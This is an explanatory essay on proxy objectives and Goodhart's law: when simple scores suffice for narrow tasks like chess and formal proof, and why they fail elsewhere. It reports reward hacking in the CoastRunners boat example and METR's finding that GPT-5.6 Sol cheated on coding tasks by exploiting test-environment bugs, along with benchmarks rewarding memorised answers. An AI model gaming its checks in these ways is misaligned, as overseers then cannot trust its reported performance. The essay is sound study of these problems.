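# When simple objectives are enough for AI systems, and when human irrationality, hypocrisy and context make them fail

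## Proxy objectives and the claim about narrow tasks

Developers train an AI system toward something they can measure, such as a game score, a passed test, a click, or a thumbs-up from a user. People usually want something else from the system, and often nobody has written it down. Much of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want them to, deals with this gap. The gap does little harm in some tasks but seems to cause problems in others. One family of explanations is that people make systematic mistakes, profess things they do not act on, and care about far more than any score covers.

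The *true objective* is what the people concerned want from a system, whether or not anyone can write it down. A *proxy objective*, or proxy, is the measurable quantity that developers train or tell the system to maximise instead. *Proxy failure* occurs when increasing the proxy eventually leads to worse results on the true objective.

The gap between a proxy and the true objective is wider for some tasks than for others. In chess, the true objective is to win under the rules, and the obvious proxy of one point for a win, half for a draw and nothing for a loss matches it almost exactly. For booking a meeting, the true objective is to find a time that suits everybody without annoying anyone, and a likely proxy is a calendar entry that all the invited people have accepted. That works most of the time, though an assistant could also score well by proposing seven in the morning to junior staff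 who dare not refuse. For choosing what a person reads each day, a likely proxy is clicks or minutes spent reading, but the true objective is hard even to state. The reader may want to know what is going on, to enjoy the half hour, and not to become angrier over the year, and may never have thought about how much of one to give up for another.

Alignment researchers mostly treat "what people want" as a matter of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this approach, which it finds dominant in both the theory and the practice of the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The usual account of the true objective may therefore already contain a proxy.

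### Where the objective comes from

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to favour actions that bring more reward, with the aim of maximising the expected sum of rewards over time. In the classic version, a person writes the reward by hand, so the objective is only as good as that person's foresight. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) repeats a standard example, in which a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Developers of language models also use hand-written rewards, which automatically check a maths answer or a piece of code. When there is no right answer, as in choosing the better of two poems, they use human preferences, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains, and base the reward on people's ratings.

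*Imitation learning* needs no reward. Human demonstrators do the task, and training makes the system more likely to do what they did in the same situation. McGill University's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* call the simplest form behaviour cloning. A meeting-booking assistant could learn this way from the sent mail of a few hundred secretaries, without anyone having to define a good booking. Because the objective is to copy the demonstrators, the system also learns their faults, and at best it does about as well as they did.

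*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of record differently. The system infers a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour, then trains by reinforcement learning on that reward. A system with the right reward could pursue the person's aims better than the person does, but the same behaviour can have different explanations. A chess player who leaves a queen where the opponent can take it may have blundered, or may be letting a child win. To infer the preference from the move, the system needs an assumption about how this player's preferences turn into moves, and a theorem by the alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann shows that it cannot get that assumption from behaviour alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a more everyday difficulty with demonstrations, which is that people often do not demonstrate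 the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. A driver who speeds, for example, may well want a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit.

### Goodhart's law and optimisation pressure

All three methods leave the system with a proxy. A well-known warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

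The slogan is too strong as a universal statement, because a proxy can be good for ranking ordinary options even if it is bad for choosing extreme ones. Whether it fails depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard a process searches for high values of the proxy. Picking the more-clicked of two articles applies light pressure, while picking the most-clicked of ten million applies heavy pressure, as does generating new articles until one gets more clicks than anything a human journalist has written.

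In a simple model of proxy failure, the proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the true objective and ξ is the error, the part of the score unrelated to what people want. Optimization pressure increases as we raise a threshold m and keep only the options whose score M exceeds it. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the average of G among the remaining options rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the proxy loses its correlation with G among the top options, but the average still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the average stays below its maximum. In the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

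Which of these happens depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. Suppose G and ξ are uncorrelated and both follow bell curves, so extreme values are very rare, and G varies more than ξ. If their variances are a and b, the average of G among the surviving options grows roughly as m × a/(a + b), where m is the threshold the score has to clear. When a is four times b, that average is about four fifths of the threshold. Heavy selection pressure works in this case, because the top-scoring options would all be good, even though comparing their scores would tell someone little about which is better.

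If ξ has a heavy tail, so that enormous errors are uncommon but not negligible, while G has a light one, then an option with an extremely high score most likely owes it to a large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi go further with an example in which large errors tend to occur with low values of G. In that example, the average of G shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now measures how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If b is 3, doubling the threshold m cuts the average of G to a quarter.

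They built that example to make a point, so it doesn't show how common such errors are in practice, and they call for empirical work on which tasks have heavy-tailed errors. The opposite result can also occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail. An imperfect proxy therefore does not by itself imply disaster. The outcome depends on what the worst errors look like and whether the system can reach them.

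The model leaves open where the errors come from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) goes through four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had identified:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, who will on average be less outstanding at basketball than they are tall. A sensible statistical discount deals with most of this.
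- Extremal: the search leaves the range in which the correlation held. This is harder to see coming, because the change can be sharp and the ordinary cases give no sign of it.
- Causal: proxy and goal share a cause, and pushing on one does nothing for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, may pick up length as a sign of quality, and selecting on it gets longer answers that are no better.
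- Adversarial: somebody, possibly the system itself, deliberately games the proxy.

Extremal failure also affects attempts to measure human values directly. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, Armstrong imagines a town with only two kinds of weather, bright sun and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature all change together, so any one of them can serve as a measure of the weather. If the town also had rain or merely cloudy days, these measures would no longer agree. He thinks the same is true of the usual ways of finding out what people value, such as watching what they do, asking them, or noting what they regret. These methods roughly agree in everyday life, but a capable AI system could take people far from everyday life. People would partly want it to, since a world without absolute poverty would also be far from everyday life.

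### Two meanings of "narrow"

If proxies fail at the extremes, an obvious response is to ask less of the system. Two alignment researchers made "narrow" the usual word for this, but they use it in different senses.

Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two ways an AI system could learn what its user wants. In ambitious value learning, the system learns the user's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing the user's goals after the user's death, and it might spend months on subgoals the user would never have picked. In narrow value learning, the system learns the user's current subgoals, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors the user would recognise as errors, but it does not replace the user's short-term plans with better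 ones of its own.

The ambitious version has to settle questions that people are unsure about or answer inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and then extend the answers to situations nobody has met. Christiano doubts there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of these cases. The narrow version avoids most of these problems, but he also considers it limited, because a machine that can plan much better than people will eventually be worth using for plans no person would have thought of, and that requires far more than correcting recognisable slips.

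He still thinks that narrow learning can achieve more than it seems to. Some subgoals are broad, such as keeping effective control of the AI systems one deploys. A system might also learn enough to help people deliberate with fewer mistakes, and leave the big questions to that deliberation. Or people with narrow assistants might become capable of very sophisticated plans themselves. One weak point is that a subgoal is only a means to something else. If someone wants an appointment on Tuesday and a phone call settles the matter on Monday, the appointment is worthless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods of learning rewards blur the distinction between means and ends, because they give high reward to states that a person expects to lead to good things, even if the states themselves bring nothing. The paper constructs a simple example in which a slight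 confusion of this sort leads to severe misalignment, which shows that this can happen but not that it usually does.

Rohin Shah uses "ambitious" much as Christiano does. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he describes the aim as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, good enough that a system maximising it could make the world better than people could have made it themselves. He uses "narrow" differently from Christiano, for anything that produces the behaviour people want within some domain, without an expectation that it will generalise to new circumstances. Imitation counts, even if the system represents no preferences. Narrowness also comes in degrees. A program that learns which food somebody likes is narrower than one that learns their life goals.

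Christiano uses "narrow" to describe which preferences the system learns, while Shah uses it to describe the range of situations in which the system behaves well. When a reader pointed out the difference, Shah agreed that the definitions differ but thought both referred to the same thing. They often do, but not in a case like "keep the user in control". Christiano would count this as narrow because it is a subgoal, yet a system acting on it would need to behave well in almost every situation.

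A third notion, the narrow *task*, concerns the job rather than the learning. A narrow task has a limited set of actions and effects, and someone can define success at it without a model of human psychology. Chess fits this definition, but choosing what a person reads does not. Booking a meeting falls somewhere between, depending on how much the assistant may do to get people to accept.

### The claim

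Christiano also gives the clearest short version of the claim that simple objectives suffice for some tasks and fail for others, though he was discussing goal inference specifically. He writes that inferring a person's goals from behaviour is feasible in domains narrow enough that people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. It can work for driving from one place to another, but it "probably can't work for designing a city, running a company, or setting good policies."

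The strongest form of the claim is unqualified and covers all three training methods. On this view, a proxy that ignores nearly everything about human beings is enough for a narrow task, and a more capable system just does the task better. For any other task, the objective will diverge from the true one under heavy optimisation, whether developers write it by hand, copy it from demonstrations or infer it from behaviour, and neither more data nor more computing power will fix the problem. Three separate causes could make this true.

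**Irrationality** is the systematic departure of people's choices from what serves their own preferences. Because these departures are systematic, they don't average out over many observations as random slips do. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Davey (2018) gives the example of people who say when they are relaxed that they want to eat healthily, but whose later choices don't match. A system that learns from those choices learns the lapses along with the preference.

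**Hypocrisy** is professing one standard, often to gain by it, while acting on another. Armstrong remarks that nobody expects an honest answer about values in a political debate or a courtroom. Actions can also be a pretence. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox baseball team were trying to lose, and anyone who assumed they were playing to win would have blamed the result on bad play. From outside, hypocrisy can look just like the dieter's lapse, since words and actions disagree in both cases. But words are probably a better guide than actions to what the dieter wants, and a worse guide to what the hypocrite wants, so a system that detects only the mismatch cannot determine which to discount.

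**Wider context** is everything people care about that an action can affect and the proxy does not mention. It would still cause proxies to fail if every user were perfectly rational and honest, because the objective would still be incomplete. It also casts doubt on the claim that simple objectives are enough for narrow tasks. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that when a system can choose among all possible policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. A reward for a narrow task is therefore always hackable when the true reward covers everything people value.

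This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition counts any disagreement between the two rankings, however far-fetched. The paper itself calls the definition arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would count as a disagreement, though no robot will discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. The paper also notes that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. The proof also depends on the range of policies available. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, useful unhackable proxies exist. This suggests that a narrow task is safe largely because of limits on what the system can do, and less because of the quality of the score. A chess program that can only return legal moves has few ways to harm anything outside the game. If a system received the same point for a win but had access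 to the opponent's computer, its task would no longer be narrow.

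## Why a simple score is enough for chess, proofs and similar tasks

A simple score is safe in chess partly because the program can take only a limited set of actions. The rules also determine who has won regardless of how the players feel, and a program can lose a million practice games without harming anything. To find out which of these features matter, one can trace an action from the system to the person who wants something from it and look for places where human psychology could make a difference.

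### Five conditions for an adequate proxy

There seem to be five such places, and each gives a condition under which a proxy may ignore psychology.

1. A rule fixes what counts as success, and the people concerned accept it beforehand. Checkmate ends the game whether or not the winner deserved it. Success in planning a holiday depends on what the travellers turn out to enjoy, and a system needs some model of them to predict that.
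2. The check is cheap and exact. It has to be cheap because training needs a score for every attempt, and there may be millions. Exact means correct on every output the system could produce, including ones that no person would think of. In the model M = G + ξ, the error ξ is then zero everywhere the search can reach, so no amount of selection can favour large errors.
3. The system's actions touch little outside the task. If they touch more, people will care about effects that the score omits.
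4. The score does not depend on anyone's mood or opinion. Having a rule doesn't guarantee this. Figure skating has a long rulebook, but judges award the marks, so a skater gains by impressing the judges. A system whose score comes from people can raise it by working on the people.
5. People can see errors and undo them. If the check turns out to have a gap, they close it and train again, and the failure has cost them some time.

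Human irrationality and hypocrisy cannot affect a score that meets the conditions on rules and opinions, because the score isn't based on what people choose or say. The limit on outside effects deals with the wider context. Being able to undo errors protects against having been wrong about the other conditions. People still use judgement to set the rule and the check, but they do so before training starts, when the system cannot influence them.

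A proxy can work without meeting all five conditions if the system optimises for it only lightly. The conditions apply to a particular use, not to a whole activity such as chess. For example, a chess program for teaching children should probably lose sometimes, and the rules of chess don't determine when.

### AlphaZero

The classic case is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Earlier chess programs relied on knowledge that specialists had written in, such as keeping the king safe in the middle game and using it actively in the endgame. AlphaZero was given only the rules and started from random play. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and beat a world-champion program in each.

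AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and produces two things: a probability p(a) for each legal move a, and an estimate v of the final result, between −1 and +1. A search then plays out many continuations in simulation, guided by these numbers, and arrives at better move probabilities π(a). The program picks its moves from π, for both sides, until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

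(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term trains the network to predict results better, and the second moves its first guesses toward the moves that the search preferred. A small penalty also keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Only z, the game's result, carries information about the purpose of the game, and it comes from the rules. The program never sees a human game, so it has no human blunders to copy or identify.

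The chess version played about 44 million training games in roughly nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A quick check matters at this scale, because a grandmaster who spent one minute judging each game would have needed about 84 years, working nonstop.

The score also depends only on the result of the game, not on how the program plays. Rewarding captured pieces would give the program feedback much earlier in each game, but it might then win pieces and lose the game. The developers gave up that early feedback and got a score that matches the goal.

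*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The same training method worked for each game because each had its own rules and an exact result, while most human activities have neither.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Language models can learn in a similar way if developers find questions with checkable answers. A *verifiable reward* is a reward computed by a mechanical check, such as a proof checker or a test suite, with no human judgement at the time of scoring. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach widely known in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its simplest version, R1-Zero, used only rule-based rewards, and each round of training had three steps.

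First, the model writes a group of complete answers to one question, such as a competition maths problem. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Each contains long reasoning followed by a final result.

A program then scores the answers. For maths, it reads the result from a marked place and compares it with the known answer, and for code, it runs the program the model wrote. A further reward depends on whether the answer follows the required format.

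Finally, training makes the better answers more likely. The algorithm, called group relative policy optimisation, compares each reward r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every word in the two right answers and lowers the probability of every word in the other six. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

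The maths check tests only the final answer, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out gets full credit, and training reinforces both mistakes. Over many questions, training presumably favours sound reasoning because it reaches correct answers more often, but the reward only guarantees that the final answers improve.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that DeepSeek deliberately avoided learned reward models during large-scale reasoning training, to prevent the model from exploiting their errors. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added learned rewards in a last stage to score helpfulness and safety, which no rule could score. Another survey, *DeepSeek-Inspired Exploration of RL-based LLMs and Synergy with Wireless Networks* (2025), describes the difficulty of writing reward rules for specific domains as a significant obstacle to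 using rule-based rewards elsewhere. This is roughly what the five conditions would predict. The algorithm can run on any numerical score, but it is hard to find a score worth maximising.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has since become the best evidence of what AI systems can do when their answers can be checked. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that scores on its existing maths benchmarks are now too close to the maximum to show further progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company then expanded its tests on research problems.

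OpenAI credits its model GPT-6 Astra with solving or making substantial progress on problems that had been open for decades, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The model also translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

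On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. They fall into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and with it a construction that two further manuscripts relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

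About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The rest are about as reliable as any unreviewed paper, or perhaps slightly less so, because a process that picks attempts by how convincing they look will also pick convincing mistakes, and 4,000 problems give it many chances to. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the results without a Lean check, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one with a formal check.

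A successful Lean check deserves a lot of trust, but only for the theorem exactly as the Lean code states it. If someone has translated the statement wrongly, the proof will be a valid proof of something else. This happened to OpenAI in 2022, when a reader noticed that one of its formal problems, translated by student contractors, gave the function f a formula that belonged to the function g. Polu (2022), replying for the company, agreed that the mistake had made the problem much easier, and added that the proof remained valid for the statement as written.

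A successful check also doesn't show that the paper accompanying the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It instead returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted, so the successful check was not evidence for the original argument.

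Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. At one point the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean theorem is weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that faithful translation is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve, but this is a worst-case theorem, so we can infer little from it about how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

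A formal proof meets the conditions very well if the aim is to find out whether a statement is true, but mathematicians usually want more. The Navier–Stokes manuscript has 166 dense pages, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians who believed it was correct said they had learned very little from it. Mathematicians also want authors to credit earlier work, and Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting of Astra's ten results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Lean's score for truth is about as good as a score can be, but it doesn't measure understanding or credit, which belong to the wider context of mathematics.

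### Wei's argument about verification

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), Jason Wei, an AI researcher known for his work on getting language models to reason in steps, draws a general lesson from the success of verifiable rewards. He starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, is much quicker than solving one. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay, for instance, can take longer than writing it.

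Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists his five criteria for easy verification: there is an objective right and wrong, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality with little noise, and the reward is continuous, so it can rank many answers. People can also make a task easier to verify by first writing, for example, an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

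Objectivity corresponds to the conditions above of having a rule and not depending on opinion, and speed, scale and low noise correspond to an exact check that takes little compute. Continuity seems less essential. AlphaZero learned from only three possible game results, and R1-Zero's maths answers were marked only right or wrong. Both methods got finer information by averaging over many attempts.

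The larger difference is that Wei's criteria concern how easily a system can learn a task, so they leave out what its actions do elsewhere and whether anyone can undo them. A system trained on a check learns to pass the check. If the check is exact, passing it is the same as doing the task, and the law predicts progress on the task itself. With an inexact check, the law still predicts rapid progress, but that progress may be only on the proxy. Clicks are quick to count and easy to rank by, so a news feed meets most of these criteria very well. It fails only the requirement that the check track real quality, so the cases people worry about depend almost entirely on that requirement.

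It also isn't clear that verification limits training as tightly as "proportional" suggests. Wei offers no measurement of this, and one prominent result from the same month suggests otherwise. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that AI could soon handle problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where answers are proofs in ordinary prose. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said. Weeks later, three former medallists judged that an OpenAI model had solved five of the six problems, and OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* infers that the company had found a more general method, though OpenAI did not publish the details. Skill that a model learns on tasks that are easy to check may carry over to related tasks that are hard to check. If so, the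 law understates what training can achieve, and people will have to judge more and more output that no machine can check. OpenAI already faced this problem in February 2026, when it published its attempts at ten research-level problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

### Narrow tasks whose checks have gaps

Even when a task is narrow and its aim is simple, a score can reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example from reinforcement learning, in which the company trained a system on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim was to finish first, which can be stated without referring to human psychology. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect this aim, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around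 the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

A better check can fix this fault. Points along the way are an example of *shaping rewards*, which developers add because a reward that comes only at the finish is hard to learn from. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and the reward for a step from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A boat that circles back to where it started then gains nothing overall, because the pluses and minuses cancel, whereas targets that reappear give it points on every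 lap. The bad score did no damage because the other four conditions held. The failure happened inside a game, and anyone watching could see it.

Software tests have gaps that are harder to see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects, in which a model has to repair a fault and then pass tests it hasn't seen. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features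 that the description didn't specify. OpenAI picked these problems for their difficulty, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower, but the faulty ones it found already make up about a sixth of the set.

Such tests favor models that have seen the answer, because they reject correct solutions that lack an unwritten detail. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original fixes or details of problem statements from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled when the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly measured exposure to the benchmark during training, and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

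OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too. Some have the opposite fault, with tests so thin that an incomplete repair passes. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. This fault is the more dangerous one for training, because the reward then favours worse code. Even perfect tests would not show whether the people who maintain the software want the code. More capable systems can help to close gaps in the tests as well as exploit them. AI agents did much of the auditing, and OpenAI thinks that flaws are easier to find now than they were a short while ago.

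METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into the exploiting side in June 2026. It measures a model by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR counts as cheating any attempt that exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task disallows. The estimate depended almost entirely on how to score those attempts:

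| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Results for the same model and the same set of attempts differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on how cheating is counted. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, since the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success rewards cheating. Someone has to judge what the task was meant to require and whether each attempt respected that, although a mechanical check was supposed to make such judgement unnecessary. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

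These cases count against part of the strong claim about narrow tasks, that a more capable system just does the task better. This holds for chess, where the result is exact however cleverly a program plays. It holds for tested code only until the system is good enough to find the gaps in the tests, so a check that was adequate for last year's model may not be for the next one.

The ratings below compare five tasks on the five conditions. They are judgements about typical uses. Driving and news selection are there mainly for contrast.

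| Condition | Chess | Formal proof | Tested code | Driving | News selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule fixes success | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Partly: tests stand in for the request | Partly: traffic law leaves out courtesy | No |
| The check is cheap and exact | Yes | Yes | Cheap but not exact | No: serious errors are rare and take many miles to show | Clicks are cheap to count but not exact |
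| Actions touch little outside the task | Yes | Yes | Only in a sealed test environment | No | No |
| The score is independent of mood and opinion | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly: comfort matters | No |
| People can see errors and undo them | Yes | Mostly: a wrong statement can go unnoticed | Often, before release | No: injuries are permanent | Rarely: harm is slow and hard to trace |

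## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Many things take resources to keep, so a system that maximises a score can often raise it by giving up things the score leaves out and using those resources elsewhere. For example, a news site could spend its foreign correspondents' salaries on headlines that get more clicks, so a system that controls the budget and maximises clicks would dismiss the correspondents. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically and proves what happens when the optimisation is carried to completion.

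### Every omitted feature falls to its minimum

The model describes the world with n numbers, called features, each standing for something people care about, and more of a feature is always better. *True utility* measures how well the world meets the true objective, and it depends on all n features. The proxy depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. Features use up resources, and a state of the world is possible only if its features together use no more than a fixed amount. Each feature also has a lower bound. The system starts from the current state and changes the world bit by bit, by any route, until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows.

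Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every feature that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. Suppose that an omitted feature is still above its lower bound at the end. The system could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy, then raise its score by spending the freed resources on a feature that the proxy does count. This contradicts the assumption that the score was already as high as possible.

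Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a site that recommends content. Its four features are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a true utility of 18. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, so true utility falls to about 14.1. When they ran their version of the example, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same thing happened whichever two features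 were in the proxy.

The philosopher Sven Neth gives a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization* that can be worked through by hand. It has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Within that limit, true utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

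Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6. This table shows one of many routes the system can take from there, where it gives up beauty only when it has to. The last column shows how fast beauty falls as happiness rises.

| State (x, y) | Proxy x | True utility x + y | Beauty lost per unit of happiness gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 | none yet |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
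| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 | 9 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 | 19 |

At first there are spare resources, so the system can raise happiness without reducing beauty. Once those run out, it can raise happiness only by giving up beauty, and each unit of beauty it gives up adds less happiness than the one before. The last unit adds less than 0.1, but the system still gives it up because its score rises. It ends with 4.25 happiness and no beauty, which is 1.75 worse than the start.

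The theorem assumes that having less of an omitted feature always frees resources for the proxy. This is often false when one good thing depends on another. For example, a farm that maximises its wheat harvest over thirty years needs fertile soil, even if the score counts only wheat. The theorem also assumes that the system can trade omitted features for the proxy, which a chess program cannot do. Finally, the proof shows where the process ends but, as Neth notes, not how long it takes to get there unless one assumes more about the route.

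### When people end up worse off

Even where the theorem applies, people may gain from the proxy. If Neth's world starts at (2, 2), worth 4, the system still ends at (4.25, 0), and people are slightly better off than before. They would have been much better off if someone had stopped the system at (4, 2), worth 6.

Sacrificing the omitted feature completely can even be right. In Neth's example, x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximising y leads to (0, 5), which has a true utility of 10, the highest possible. To know when a proxy does harm, we therefore need a further condition on what people value and which states are possible.

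Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is *compactness*. It concerns the set of states that are possible with the available resources and at least as good as a given level of true utility, ignoring the lower bounds on features. Roughly, the condition requires that, for every such level, moving far enough in any direction leads out of the set, because the state either requires too many resources or falls below that level. They prove that every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage if and only if this condition holds, provided that the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough.

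Neth considers this condition too weak because of that proviso. In his example with 2^x + 2^y, which satisfies compactness, people who start at (2, 2) gain a little, but only because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, the system would end at about (4.32, −10), for a total of −5.68. The theorem shows that great harm would follow if things could get bad enough, but in a given case they may not be able to.

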